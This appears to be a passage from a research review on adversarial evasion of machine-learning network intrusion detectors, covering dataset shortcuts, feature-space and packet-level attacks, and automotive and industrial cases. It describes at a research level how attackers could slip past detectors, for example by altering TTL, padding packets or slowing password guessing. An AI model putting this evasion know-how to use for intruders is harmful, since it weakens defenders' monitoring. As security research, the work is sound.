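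These problems extend beyond network traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten pitfalls that are widespread in security research, even in papers at top conferences. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists all ten, and the network audits supply examples of inaccurate labels, spurious correlations, and, in the comparison with LUCID, weak baselines. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the seven datasets. All but a few showed no sign that anyone had checked the raw packets, and none gave any sign that the researchers knew some of the attacks had failed.

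### Running a detector on another network

A shortcut that depends on one test network should stop working on another. Atif and Ali tested this alongside their comparison of a language model with classical models. They trained XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, and tested it on the network its training data came from and on another network. They used the same features for both datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then removed suspicious features in three stages. Because the classes were balanced, the share of benign flows flagged, in the last column, can be calculated from the two columns before it.

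| Features removed | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed, other network | Benign flows flagged, other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.05 | 97% | about 38% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 | 99% | about 4% |
| TTL, packet lengths, server TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.81 | 13% | about 27% |

The F1 on the original network hardly changed, so it did not indicate which version would work elsewhere. With only the TTL removed, the detector flagged benign flows on the other network about ten times as often as attacks, apparently because some cue that marked attacks on the original network marked benign traffic there. Removing the packet lengths made the F1 slightly worse, which suggests that several features carried the trace and that deleting the most obvious one would not remove it.

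Even the best version would be unusable because it raises alerts on 27% of benign traffic, more than any operator could handle. Its F1 of 0.81 may be optimistic, because Atif and Ali chose the final set of features by its score on the second network, which was then no longer an independent test.

Besides relying on shortcuts, a detector may transfer poorly because the attack types in the two datasets barely overlap and it has never seen the new ones. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) cites an estimate that public datasets cover only 33% of known attacks. But Atif and Ali changed only the features between the stages, so new attack types cannot explain the jump from 0.03 to 0.81. They also cite Cantone and colleagues, who found the same collapse with four classifiers and four datasets.

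### Why shortcuts make evasion cheap

An attacker can change a cue that plays no part in the attack without weakening the attack, which isn't true of the number of password guesses per minute. Flood and colleagues demonstrated this on UNSW-NB15 with an attack that needs no gradients and no knowledge of the model. They edited the feature vectors of the malicious flows so that all of them appeared to use UDP and had the TTL values of benign traffic. They compared their results with those published for AJSMA, a saliency-map attack that follows rules about which feature values are valid.

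| Attack | Success on the model it was computed for | Success on other neural networks | Success on decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJSMA | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| TTL and protocol edited | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple attack was not computed for any particular model, so its result in the first column is just another test. Flood and colleagues could not reproduce AJSMA's evaluation exactly, but the gap on decision trees is too large for that to matter much. They concluded that UNSW-NB15 cannot be used to rank evasion attacks, because anyone can reach a perfect score by changing two kinds of feature.

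The two edits would not be equally practical for a real attacker. The sender's computer sets the TTL, so changing it takes little effort. Switching from TCP to UDP would make a password-guessing attack fail against a server that accepts only TCP connections. The experiment counted the switch as valid because AJSMA's rules allowed it.

Defenders can use the same idea as a test. Flood and colleagues trained a random forest that recognised web attacks in ISCX 2012, an older dataset, almost perfectly, mainly from the number of bytes sent each way. When they changed the byte counts without any guidance from the model, its F1 quickly fell. An engineer can run this check on any feature that an attacker can change without breaking the attack.

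None of these audits shows that any attacker has used such a cue. They examined recorded traffic and models in laboratories, and a commercial detector trained on other traffic may have different shortcuts. An attacker might also evade detection without intending to, since a detector that recognises attacks by the TTL of one test machine could miss an attacker who uses a different operating system.

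### Predictive but fragile features

The TTL predicts the label only within one recording. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples can arise even when a model learns patterns that hold generally. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make. A very useful feature may not be robust at all. Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features because both lower the loss, and an attacker then changes the non-robust ones.

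In their main experiment, they altered images slightly until a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those labels. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new classifier still did well on unaltered images. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes. This would also explain why attacks on one model often work on another, since two models trained on similar data can learn the same fragile features.

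Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether fragile features are still useful when models learn by methods other than training on labels. If the features were as useful as they seem, these methods should also produce good general representations from them. The paper found that the features lose most of their usefulness, and concluded that they are closer to shortcuts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of model weights. Better data would not obviously remove these bugs. All these experiments used images, so how far the account applies to network flows is an open question.

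### Is the data at fault, or the loss?

The audits suggest a rival explanation for evasion. Minimising the loss may work well enough, and detectors may fail because they can score well on the data by learning the wrong things. This explanation is convincing for poor transfer between networks. When Atif and Ali kept the training method and changed only the features, the share of missed attacks fell from 97% to 13%.

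The evidence is less clear for evasion. elShehaby and Matrawy used Liu's corrected data, removed timestamps and flow identifiers, and never used raw IP addresses as numerical inputs. With 30 or more features, their detectors reached F1 scores of at least 0.995, but gradient attacks still succeeded. This suggests that bad labels don't fully explain the attacks' success. The data may still be part of the explanation, because correcting labels doesn't change the design of the test network, and the attacks could change features that a real attacker may not control.

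Ilyas and colleagues' work on images has a similar ambiguity. They also built a training set that contained only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. But they used a model trained against attacks to decide which features were robust, so the classifier's robustness came partly from a different loss, not from better data alone.

The slowed password-guessing program shows why better data may not be enough. A detector could learn from a faultless recording that a short connection with many packets is a real sign of fast guessing, and the attacker could still evade it by slowing down. An engineer could also record slow attacks, but adding altered attacks to the training data is close to training with the worst-case loss, so the two explanations partly overlap.

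An experiment could test whether the data or the loss is the main problem. Researchers would record the same attacks across many machines, networks and settings, and confirm on an unseen network that a detector trained on this data no longer depends on traces of the recording. They would then train one detector with the ordinary loss and another with the worst-case loss, and test both on attacks altered only in ways that keep them working. If the data is the main problem, the two detectors should resist about equally well. If the loss is the main problem, the detector trained with the ordinary loss should recognise unaltered attacks on the new network but still miss many of the altered ones.

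## Experiments that perturb feature vectors

Researchers usually test evasion attacks on a public dataset of network flows already converted to feature vectors, without sending any traffic over a network. They train a detector on most of the vectors and measure its accuracy on the rest. They then alter the test vectors with an attack algorithm, such as the fast gradient sign method, and report how far the detector's accuracy falls on the altered vectors.

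These experiments need little compute. One of the more thorough studies below ran five repetitions in 76 minutes on a single cloud graphics card. They are also common. Espindola, Santin and Casimiro (2026) surveyed 94 studies from 2022 to 2025 and found "persistent biases toward feature-space manipulation", along with over-optimistic assumptions about what attackers know. An earlier survey, *SoK* (2023), raised the same concern as NIST about unrealistic examples.

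### Early studies

By 2018, researchers had applied the main attacks on image classifiers to intrusion detection. A study by Wang that year ran DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, tested three network designs on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, with only five input features each. Accuracy before the attacks was 96% or 97%. DeepFool cut the accuracy of a recurrent network on UNSW-NB15 by almost 85%, while the other four attacks roughly halved it. The ranking of the attacks varied between models, and on NSL-KDD the Carlini-Wagner attack did the most damage to the recurrent network.

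DeepFool has no limit on the size of its changes, so a large drop in accuracy is expected, and a fair comparison with attacks that have a limit would also need the size of each change. Each set of five features also included a category, either the protocol or the network service, encoded as a number. A gradient attack can move that number to a value halfway between two protocols.

Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020), in *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier*, attacked a classifier of network alerts that they had trained partly on fake attack records from a second neural network. They hoped this training would make the classifier harder to fool, but repeated fast-gradient steps still fooled it. They altered only attack records and aimed for the label "non-attack", which is what a real attacker would want. Some of the 2026 studies use a looser test.

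### The 35.7% result

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, put tighter limits on the attacker, who could change 22 of the 65 features, none by more than 20%, and saw only whether the detector labelled each attempt benign or malicious. They trained three neural networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked 50,000 malicious flows with five methods. The best methods evaded two of the networks 35.7% of the time. At most 21.9% of flows evaded the third, a convolutional network.

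The most efficient method, Pointwise, adds noise to a flow until it evades the detector, then restores the original features one at a time for as long as the flow still evades detection. It needed about 360 attempts per success, while another method with a similar success rate needed 54,000.

The overall rate hides large differences between attack classes. The table breaks down Pointwise's 35.7% against the simplest of the three networks.

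| Attack class | Share of flows | Success rate | Points of the 35.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 10.4% | 99.0% | 10.3 |
| FTP password guessing | 10.4% | 68.1% | 7.1 |
| HOIC flood | 10.4% | 68.2% | 7.1 |
| Infiltration | 10.4% | 56.1% | 5.9 |
| Bot | 10.4% | 40.2% | 4.2 |
| Nine other classes | 47.8% | – | 1.1 |

The first two rows appear to be the classes that, according to *NetSentry*, contain only connection requests and resets. If so, nearly half of the evasion involved attacks that never took place.

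Infiltration has a different problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network to name attack types, it labelled 97% of unaltered infiltration flows benign, yet attacks on it succeeded only about 75% of the time for this class. Most of those successes must have been flows that the detector already missed. The two-label network in the table may have had the same weakness. Without these three classes, the attack success rate against it would be about 18%.

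Six of the 22 altered features describe packets, bytes and TCP window sizes, although the paper's abstract attributes the result to altering "only" time-based features. Several of these six were among the features that changed most. The number of packets sent changed by 11.5% on average, and the gaps between packets by about 2%. Seven of the 22 features depend on the other machine's responses, which the attacker can influence only indirectly.

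When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the model's gradients and let every feature change by up to 20%, the average success rate against two-label detectors rose to 68% for the fast gradient sign method and 91% for its iterative version. They used the resulting examples only to train a defence, and noted that some might not be valid flows.

### Attacking decision trees

Random forests and XGBoost are among the strongest detectors on flow features, but their trees give an attacker no gradient to follow.

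In a small example, a forest has three one-question trees that decide by majority vote. One tree votes for an attack if the scaled duration is below 0.15, another if the packet count is above 0.28, and the third if the byte count is above 0.25. The password-guessing flow used earlier, (0.10, 0.30, 0.30), gets all three votes. An attacker can train a neural network to imitate the forest and change the flow along the network's slopes, which should point towards a longer connection with fewer packets and bytes. A step of 0.03 in each feature gives (0.13, 0.27, 0.27), which still gets two votes, so the alert stands. A step of 0.06 gives (0.16, 0.24, 0.24), which gets none. The method fails if the network's slopes point away from the forest's thresholds.

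Two studies from 2026 tested such transfer and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a random forest and two neural networks, one of them convolutional, to sort traffic from connected household and industrial devices into benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack. They attacked the neural networks directly and tested the forest on the examples made against the convolutional network.

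| Attack and budget | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

They concluded that hard thresholds make forests brittle and recommended convolutional neural networks for computer networks under attack. They also found that the F1 score for scans and other reconnaissance fell by up to 78%, while the score for password guessing barely changed under similar conditions.

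In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks on the corrected CICIDS2017 data and set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate. The attacks could alter the 42 of 82 features that the attacker's machine can influence. Adversarial examples transferred from a substitute network hardly affected the two tree-based models, which still caught at least 99.9% of altered flows at a perturbation budget of 0.5.

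A transferred attack may fail only because the substitute model approximates the trees poorly, so Zaro also attacked the trees directly. One search changed one feature at a time and kept any change that lowered the detector's score. Another took the thresholds from the trees and tried values on either side of each. An exact solver then looked for any combination of allowed changes that would evade detection. For each tree model, it proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows had no evading version at a budget of 0.2, and at least 98.8% had none at 0.5. The neural networks did worse, and at 0.5 the convolutional network caught only 19% of flows under the one-feature-at-a-time search.

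The choice of features may explain much of the disagreement. Raj and colleagues let the attack change all 30 features, including the timestamp and the flow ID. A flow ID is usually built from the two machines' addresses, and they had converted it to a whole number. If a million IDs were numbered in order, a budget of 0.01 standard deviations would let the attack shift an ID by about 2,900 places, quite possibly to one for a different pair of machines. A forest that had memorised which IDs belonged to attackers would then fail, even if it could recognise attacks as well as before. This is a guess, because nobody has rerun the experiment without those two features.

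Zaro removed identifiers and timestamps before training. The trees in that study may have been resistant because they used features the attacker could not change, such as the server's replies, but Zaro did not check this either.

### Language models and tabular foundation models

Even with newer kinds of model, it is unclear which design is hardest to evade. Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model they trained to read each flow as a line of text listing feature names and values. Their attack, which used no gradients, changed 23 of 29 features to move each malicious flow in UNSW-NB15 part of the way towards the average benign flow. The test set also contained an equal number of unmodified benign flows.

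| Distance moved towards the average benign flow | XGBoost, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 20% | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 40% | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 70% | 0.655 | 0.925 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.996 |

At 20%, XGBoost caught only 45% of the attacks. Its score then partly recovered, perhaps because flows crossed some thresholds that helped the attacker and others that made detection more likely. False-alarm rates stayed at 0.6% for XGBoost and 0.8% for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's higher scores did not come from flagging everything.

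Atif and Ali draw no conclusion from the last row, where every altered flow has become the same point and the test amounts to a single decision. That point is the average benign flow, and RoBERTa classified it as malicious. An average of many different flows may resemble none of them. The attack was therefore moving flows towards a point that RoBERTa already classified as malicious. An attack that moved each flow towards a real benign neighbour might do much better.

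The ranking also reversed when the models were trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which comes from another network. XGBoost had a balanced accuracy of 80% and RoBERTa 55%, where guessing would give 50%. With the datasets swapped, both scored about 50%. RoBERTa was also about 5,800 times slower than XGBoost, and its results come from a single training run per condition.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are pretrained on many tables and classify a new row using labelled examples supplied with it. For each of these models, and for XGBoost, they trained a small neural network to imitate the model's probabilities, ran PGD on the imitation and replayed the altered flows against the original model. They also tested each model on flows altered by random noise within the same perturbation budget.

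The comparison with noise changed the interpretation of PGD's success rates. On CICIDS2017, PGD fooled TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did at a budget of 0.05, but only 0.6 points more often at 0.5. Almost any disturbance would have fooled the model at the larger budget, so PGD's high success rate there is little evidence that it chooses perturbations well. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of botnet traffic from connected devices, PGD kept a clear advantage. At a budget of 0.5 it changed XGBoost's label for 65% of flows, compared with 26% for noise.

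Nassiri and colleagues' XGBoost also lost up to 39 points more to PGD than to noise on CICIDS2017, whereas the performance of Zaro's XGBoost barely changed on a corrected version of the same recording. Nassiri and colleagues trained on 2,000 flows and let the attack change every feature, while Zaro trained on about 120,000 flows and kept the attack from changing almost half of the features. XGBoost's resistance to transferred attacks therefore depends on the experimental setup as well as on the model.

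### What a budget means

The size of a 0.1 budget in bytes or seconds depends on how the researchers scaled the features. Many researchers subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A few huge downloads can give byte counts a standard deviation of 100,000, and a budget of 0.1 would then let a 500-byte flow grow to 10,500 bytes or shrink to minus 9,500. For a feature with a standard deviation of 2, such as a count of flags, the same budget allows a change of 0.2 of a flag. Raj and colleagues describe 0.01 as 1% of the feature range, but features scaled this way have no fixed range.

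Zaro took logarithms before scaling, so that a budget limits the factor by which a feature can change rather than the amount added to it, and then converted the budgets back into changes in the original features. A budget of 0.05 lets the typical feature grow by 18%, 0.2 lets it almost double, and 0.5 lets it grow fivefold. At 0.5, a quarter of the features can grow by a factor of 13 or more. Zaro considers changes up to 0.2 plausible for a real attacker and treats 0.5 as a stress test.

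A percentage limit like that of Zhang and colleagues is easier to interpret, but it doesn't allow a feature whose value is zero to change. Atif and Ali define the budget as a share of a flow's distance from the average benign flow, so 20% can be a large change for one flow and a tiny one for another. Comparing these limits across studies requires converting them to bytes, packets and seconds.

### What counts as a success

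The studies also disagree about which flows to alter and what result to count.

| Study | Features the attack can change | Flows altered | Success | False-alarm rate before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 22 of 65 | Malicious | Labelled benign | About 0.6% |
| Raj and colleagues | All 30 | All | Any wrong label | Not reported |
| Atif and Ali | 23 of 29 | Malicious | Labelled benign | 0.6% and 0.8% |
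| Nassiri and colleagues | All | All that the model had labelled correctly | Any changed label | Not reported |
| Zaro | 42 of 82 | Malicious | No alert | 1% |

The figure for Zhang and colleagues follows from the precision and detection rate they report for their two-label detectors.

Counting every wrong label as an error can give the same accuracy to detectors that fail in very different ways. Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set that Raj and colleagues used, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and miss every attack. A detector that raised an alert on every flow would miss no attacks, but it would have about the same accuracy if it named the right attack for 37% of the malicious flows. The forest's reported F1 of 0.116 is close to the 0.114 that the first detector would score. This suggests that most attacks got through, but only a count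 of the labels the forest assigned after the evasion attack would confirm it.

Altering benign flows causes a similar confusion. With two labels, an altered benign flow that triggers an alert counts as a successful evasion, even though no attack went undetected. Attackers might want to flood analysts with false alarms, but that is a different attack and should be measured separately.

The test set needs unmodified benign flows, and the operator needs to know how many of them raise alerts. If the test leaves benign flows out, a detector that flags everything would look perfectly robust, with a precision of 100%, as Atif and Ali point out. Even when they are included, a low attack success rate may mean only that someone set the threshold low, and the operator can't rule this out without the number of false alerts.

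A success rate should cover only malicious flows that the detector caught before the attack. The detector had already missed most of the infiltration flows in the 35.7% result. Even a well-defined rate counts individual flows, and a scan that produces thousands of them may still raise an alert if 90% evade the detector.

### From feature vectors to real attacks

Feature-space experiments show how small changes to the features of recorded flows affect a detector's decisions. If an exact search finds no evading vector within the budget, no real flow within the same limits can evade that detector either. But an attacker may be able to exceed those limits. Slowing the password-guessing program from 4 seconds to 8.8 multiplies the duration by 2.2, more than a budget of 0.2 allows for a typical feature. Such a change may also alter the server's replies, which Zaro held fixed.

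Resistance to altered versions of known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones. Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and then tested the detectors on that family.

| Detector | Altered known attacks caught, budget up to 0.2 | Unseen attack families caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40% |
| Transformer network | 94.6% | 23% |
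| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 26% |

The first column gives the lowest detection rate across the attacks tried, and the second gives an average over six families, two of them very small. XGBoost and the random forest were equally hard to evade, but the forest detected almost twice as many flows from families absent from its training data.

A successful attack on a feature vector is harder to carry over to a network than a proof that no evasion exists. The altered features may not match any possible flow, for instance when the bytes per second no longer equal the bytes divided by the duration. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) notes that feature-space studies often assume such traffic is feasible. Changing a real packet also changes features the attacker did not intend to change. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026)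 cites these side effects as the reason that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. To measure the overestimate, researchers have to alter packets, send them and check that the attack still works.

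## Experiments that change real traffic

In traffic-space experiments, researchers change recorded packets within set rules and recompute the features. The results range from no evasion to almost complete evasion, depending on the attack, the detector's features and what the rules allow. Few researchers ran the altered traffic to check whether the attack still worked.

### What a workable attack requires

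*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four conditions that an altered attack must meet. Its examples come from software, but the conditions apply just as well to the password-guessing program.

- Available transformations: the attacker can make the change. The program can wait longer between guesses, but it cannot decide how many bytes the server sends back.
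- Preserved behaviour: the attack still works. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition as passing a chosen set of tests. Here, a test could count the guesses that reach the server.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the result would take it for the real thing. This usually needs human judgement, and researchers often skip it.
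- Survival of preprocessing: the change outlasts any filtering that happens before the model sees the input. One early attack on Android malware detectors added entries to the file that declares an app's permissions. A tool that looks for unused permissions could undo it.

The list does not include a perturbation budget. Pierazzi and colleagues consider the size of the feature change less relevant in traffic space, because an attacker who can triple a connection's duration without any drawback has no reason to stop at a 10% increase.

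### From features back to packets

Feature-extraction software turns packets into numbers, but no program can reliably turn the numbers back into packets, a difficulty researchers call the inverse mapping problem. Many different flows contain 60 packets and 9,000 bytes, and some combinations, such as zero packets and 500 bytes, match no possible flow. The detector's gradient shows which direction to move each feature, but it usually can't be traced back to the packets because the extraction software isn't differentiable. An attacker instead has to search through possible changes to the traffic, either by trying random ones and keeping those that help or by looking for ones that move the features roughly as the gradient indicates.

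Extra packets raise the packet count, but they also affect the byte count, the duration and the average gap between packets. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. If x is the original feature vector, δ the intended change and η the side effects, then

features of the altered traffic = x + δ + η.

The attacker often cannot work out the side effects η in advance, and they can move the score in either direction. If an attack stops just past the boundary, as DeepFool does, even small side effects can push the flow back across it.

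Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a workable attack can exist only if some feature vector within the constraints evades the detector. They also proved that such a vector is enough if the attacker can produce every allowed combination of feature values. This condition nearly holds for images, where each pixel can change independently, but it seldom holds for network flows.

The constraints do not always prevent evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack that modifies Android malware, using a collection of 170,000 apps and assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector. The attack only added code taken from harmless apps and left the malicious code unchanged. It evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of that detector, and took a few minutes per app on average.

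### The linear detector with constraints

The linear detector from the section on attack algorithms shows how much the constraints can matter. Its weights are (2, −1, 2), and the malicious flow (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 1.5. When the attacker could change every feature freely, changing each by 0.3 was enough to bring the score to the threshold.

Suppose the first two features are the numbers of packets and bytes the attacker sends, and the third is the number of bytes the victim returns. The attack needs all its packets, so the first feature can only grow. The victim controls the third. The attacker can therefore lower the score only by raising the second feature, which has to rise by 1.5 because each unit lowers the score by 1.

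Extra bytes may also need extra packets. If each unit added to the second feature adds 0.25 to the first, it lowers the score by only 0.5 (1 − 2 × 0.25), so the second feature has to rise by 3.0. If each unit adds 0.5 to the first feature, the two effects cancel and padding doesn't lower the score.

| What the attacker can change | Change needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| All three features, freely | 0.3 in each |
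| Only the second feature can lower the score | 1.5 in the second |
| Each unit of the second adds 0.25 to the first | 3.0 in the second, 0.75 in the first |
| Each unit of the second adds 0.5 to the first | Evasion impossible |

Even raising the second feature by 1.5 might fail, because that takes it from 0.4 to 1.9, nearly twice the largest value in the training data. If the software caps scaled features at 1, the score cannot fall below 0.9, so the alert would remain.

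Side effects can also help the attacker. Suppose the extra bytes need no extra packets but make the victim send less back, lowering the third feature by 0.25 per unit. A rise of 1.0 in the second feature would then be enough.

### Counting invalid examples

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) counted how many altered feature vectors break basic rules of network traffic. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and ran seven attacks on the malicious records, including the fast gradient sign method, PGD and DeepFool. They discarded every resulting record whose protocol, service and connection flag did not fit together, such as one marked both TCP and UDP.

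Depending on the attack, up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, produced the fewest invalid examples. Grini and colleagues considered the saliency-map attack the most practical because it alters few features, and the fast gradient sign method and PGD less suitable because they alter every feature. When Grini and colleagues computed the examples on a convolutional network instead, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, PGD and DeepFool produced no valid examples. For most attacks, removing the invalid examples reduced the measured harm to the detector by 52% to 99.8%.

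These figures show that many published success rates count impossible traffic, but not how robust the detector is. Grini and colleagues discarded invalid examples, whereas an attacker who knew the rules would leave the protocol columns alone and search for a change in the other columns. The number of invalid examples also depends on how the filter treats small numerical changes. An attack that changes a service code from 1 to 0.9 breaks the rule if the filter requires exactly 1, but not if it rounds first.

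The filter is loose in other respects. The published version checks the protocol, service and flags of TCP records, so a record could pass with a byte count that does not match its other features. Grini and colleagues worked only with feature vectors. They did not build traffic from the examples that passed the filter or test whether such traffic would still work as an attack.

### Modified packets on a test network

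Han and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, changed the packets themselves. Their attacker, who never queried the detector, could delay packets and send additional ones but could not delete or reorder the originals. The attacker could add at most half as many packets as there were originally, and the modified attack could take at most five times as long as the original.

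Their main target was Kitsune, a detector built from a group of autoencoders. The table gives the share of previously flagged malicious traffic that no longer raised an alert.

| Traffic | Attacker knows the detector's features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| SSDP flood | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
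| Distributed denial of service | 56% | 33% |

A tighter limit, which allowed at most one extra packet for every five originals and at most twice the original time, usually lowered the evasion rates by 20 to 30 percentage points. Switching the same group of autoencoders from packet features to flow features reduced evasion of the botnet detector from 99% to 39%. But the switch raised evasion of a support vector machine from 40% to 85%, so neither kind of feature is reliably safer.

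In the denial-of-service experiment, the attack lowered the detector's anomaly scores by more than 99.99% on average, yet 44% of the traffic still raised alerts because its original scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of other attacks. Han and colleagues consider the fall in score a more accurate measure than the evasion rate, which depends on the detector's threshold, but operators act on alerts.

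The threshold in these tests also favored the defender. In the botnet test, Kitsune's precision of 0.98 and detection rate of 0.92 imply that it flagged about 8% of the benign packets. Reducing false alarms to a rate that analysts could handle would require a higher threshold, which would make evasion even easier.

To check that the altered attacks still worked, Han and colleagues rebuilt the original test networks with virtual machines, replayed both the original and the altered traffic, and compared their effects. In the botnet recording, for instance, the effect was that the attacker found eight open devices. The final effect was the same for all six kinds of traffic, although some attacks took longer and the floods used less bandwidth. Replaying traffic gives much better evidence that an attack still works than a rule about feature values does. The evidence is weaker for floods than for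 scans, because a flood works by volume, and a rate that overwhelms a small virtual machine may not overwhelm a large server.

### The attacker's training data

The attacker in Han and colleagues' experiment needs no access to the detector but does need benign traffic to learn from. Other black-box attacks rely on similar assumptions. In *Adv-Bot*, Debicha, Cochez and colleagues (2023) attacked detectors of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one person's control. Debicha describes the aim as avoiding detection while keeping all the botnet's functions, under as many realistic constraints as possible. When the attack changes one feature, it recalculates the features that depend on it so that the feature vector stays consistent.

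The attacker and the defender in *Adv-Bot* trained separate models on data from the same two datasets, CTU-13 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A real attacker would have to find traffic that closely resembles the defender's training data. Atif and Ali's tests showed how badly a detector can perform on a second network, and a substitute model trained on the wrong network might learn cues that the target detector does not use.

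*Adv-Bot* concluded that such detectors can be fooled. Debicha (2023), in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, lists *Adv-Bot*'s experiments, which cover detection rates, transfer between models, the size of the changes and computing time. None of them involved running a botnet with the altered traffic. Recalculating dependent features rules out some impossible feature vectors, but it cannot show that the hijacked computers would still receive and carry out their commands.

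An attacker with no substitute model may make malicious traffic easier to detect. Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2024 that padding malicious packets without knowledge of the detector can have this effect. With the linear detector, this could happen if each unit of padding adds more than 0.5 to the packet count. Every additional byte would then raise the score, and an attacker who cannot see the score could not tell.

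### Attacks inside a vehicle

Researchers have directly compared attackers with different levels of knowledge on car networks. The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus, which has no encryption and no way to verify who sent a message. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who already controls one unit and sends false sensor readings or commands. They tested six detectors on two recordings from real cars, using two variants of the basic iterative method and one of DeepFool. After each step, they rounded the altered values to numbers that the bus can carry.

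The table shows how far the detection rate fell on average, in percentage points.

| What the attacker has | Basic iterative method, shrinking steps | Basic iterative method, L2 steps | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector itself | 8 | 20 | 31 |
| Its training data | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Other data from the same recording | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Attackers with the detector's own training data did hardly better than attackers with similar data. This suggests that an attacker could meet *Adv-Bot*'s assumption without stealing the training set. But Longari and colleagues simulated the weaker attacker by splitting each recording in two, so both attackers had data from the same car. It is unknown how well the attack would evade detection if the attacker's data came from another car of the same model, or from a different model of car.

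DeepFool was the most effective method but also made the largest changes. On average, it changed the most altered signal in each message by 17% of that signal's range, compared with 8% for the L2 variant of the basic iterative method. DeepFool's steps were no longer the shortest route to the decision boundary, because the attack could alter only its own messages and had to round their values.

Results also depended heavily on the recording. Without access to the detector or its training data, DeepFool cut one simple detector's detection rate for one of two spoofing attacks from 100% to as little as 15%, but the rate for the other attack never fell below 86%. On the harder recording, most of the detectors were weak before any evasion. For attacks that gradually changed a signal, roughly two-thirds of the alerts from four of the six were already false.

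Some changes made attacks easier to detect, as blind padding can. One detector that had missed every replayed message caught 7% of them after the attack altered them. Longari and colleagues also recorded increases in detection of more than 16 points for another kind of attack. These larger increases are less reliable because they appeared even where the average change rounded to zero, which suggests a difference between test runs.

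Longari and colleagues had no test vehicle, so they judged the effect of the altered messages by comparing plots of the signals. In some cases the false signal still followed the attacker's intended path. In others, the algorithm evaded detection by moving the signal so close to its normal value that the result was almost the same as no attack. An evasion rate counts both as successes, even though in the second case the detectors' threshold effectively limited what the attacker could do.

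Timing was another obstacle, because messages on the bus arrive too quickly for an attacker to compute each change in real time. Longari and colleagues tested whether sequences computed in advance would work later. There were many suitable moments to use them for two of the 12 message types studied, but for the other ten, the traffic seldom matched the original situation closely enough.

### Industrial systems

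Factories and power plants add a physical process, such as a pump or a boiler, whose readings must be consistent with each other. *FEVA-ICS* (2026) is a platform for testing industrial detectors against black-box attackers. It compares two kinds of attack. The first uses the fast gradient sign method and PGD to compute examples on a substitute model, then transfers them to the detector. The second repeatedly queries the detector and shifts correlated features together. The query attack was consistently more effective. It is designed to keep the readings physically plausible and consistent over time, but plausible readings alone do not establish that an attack still damages the plant.

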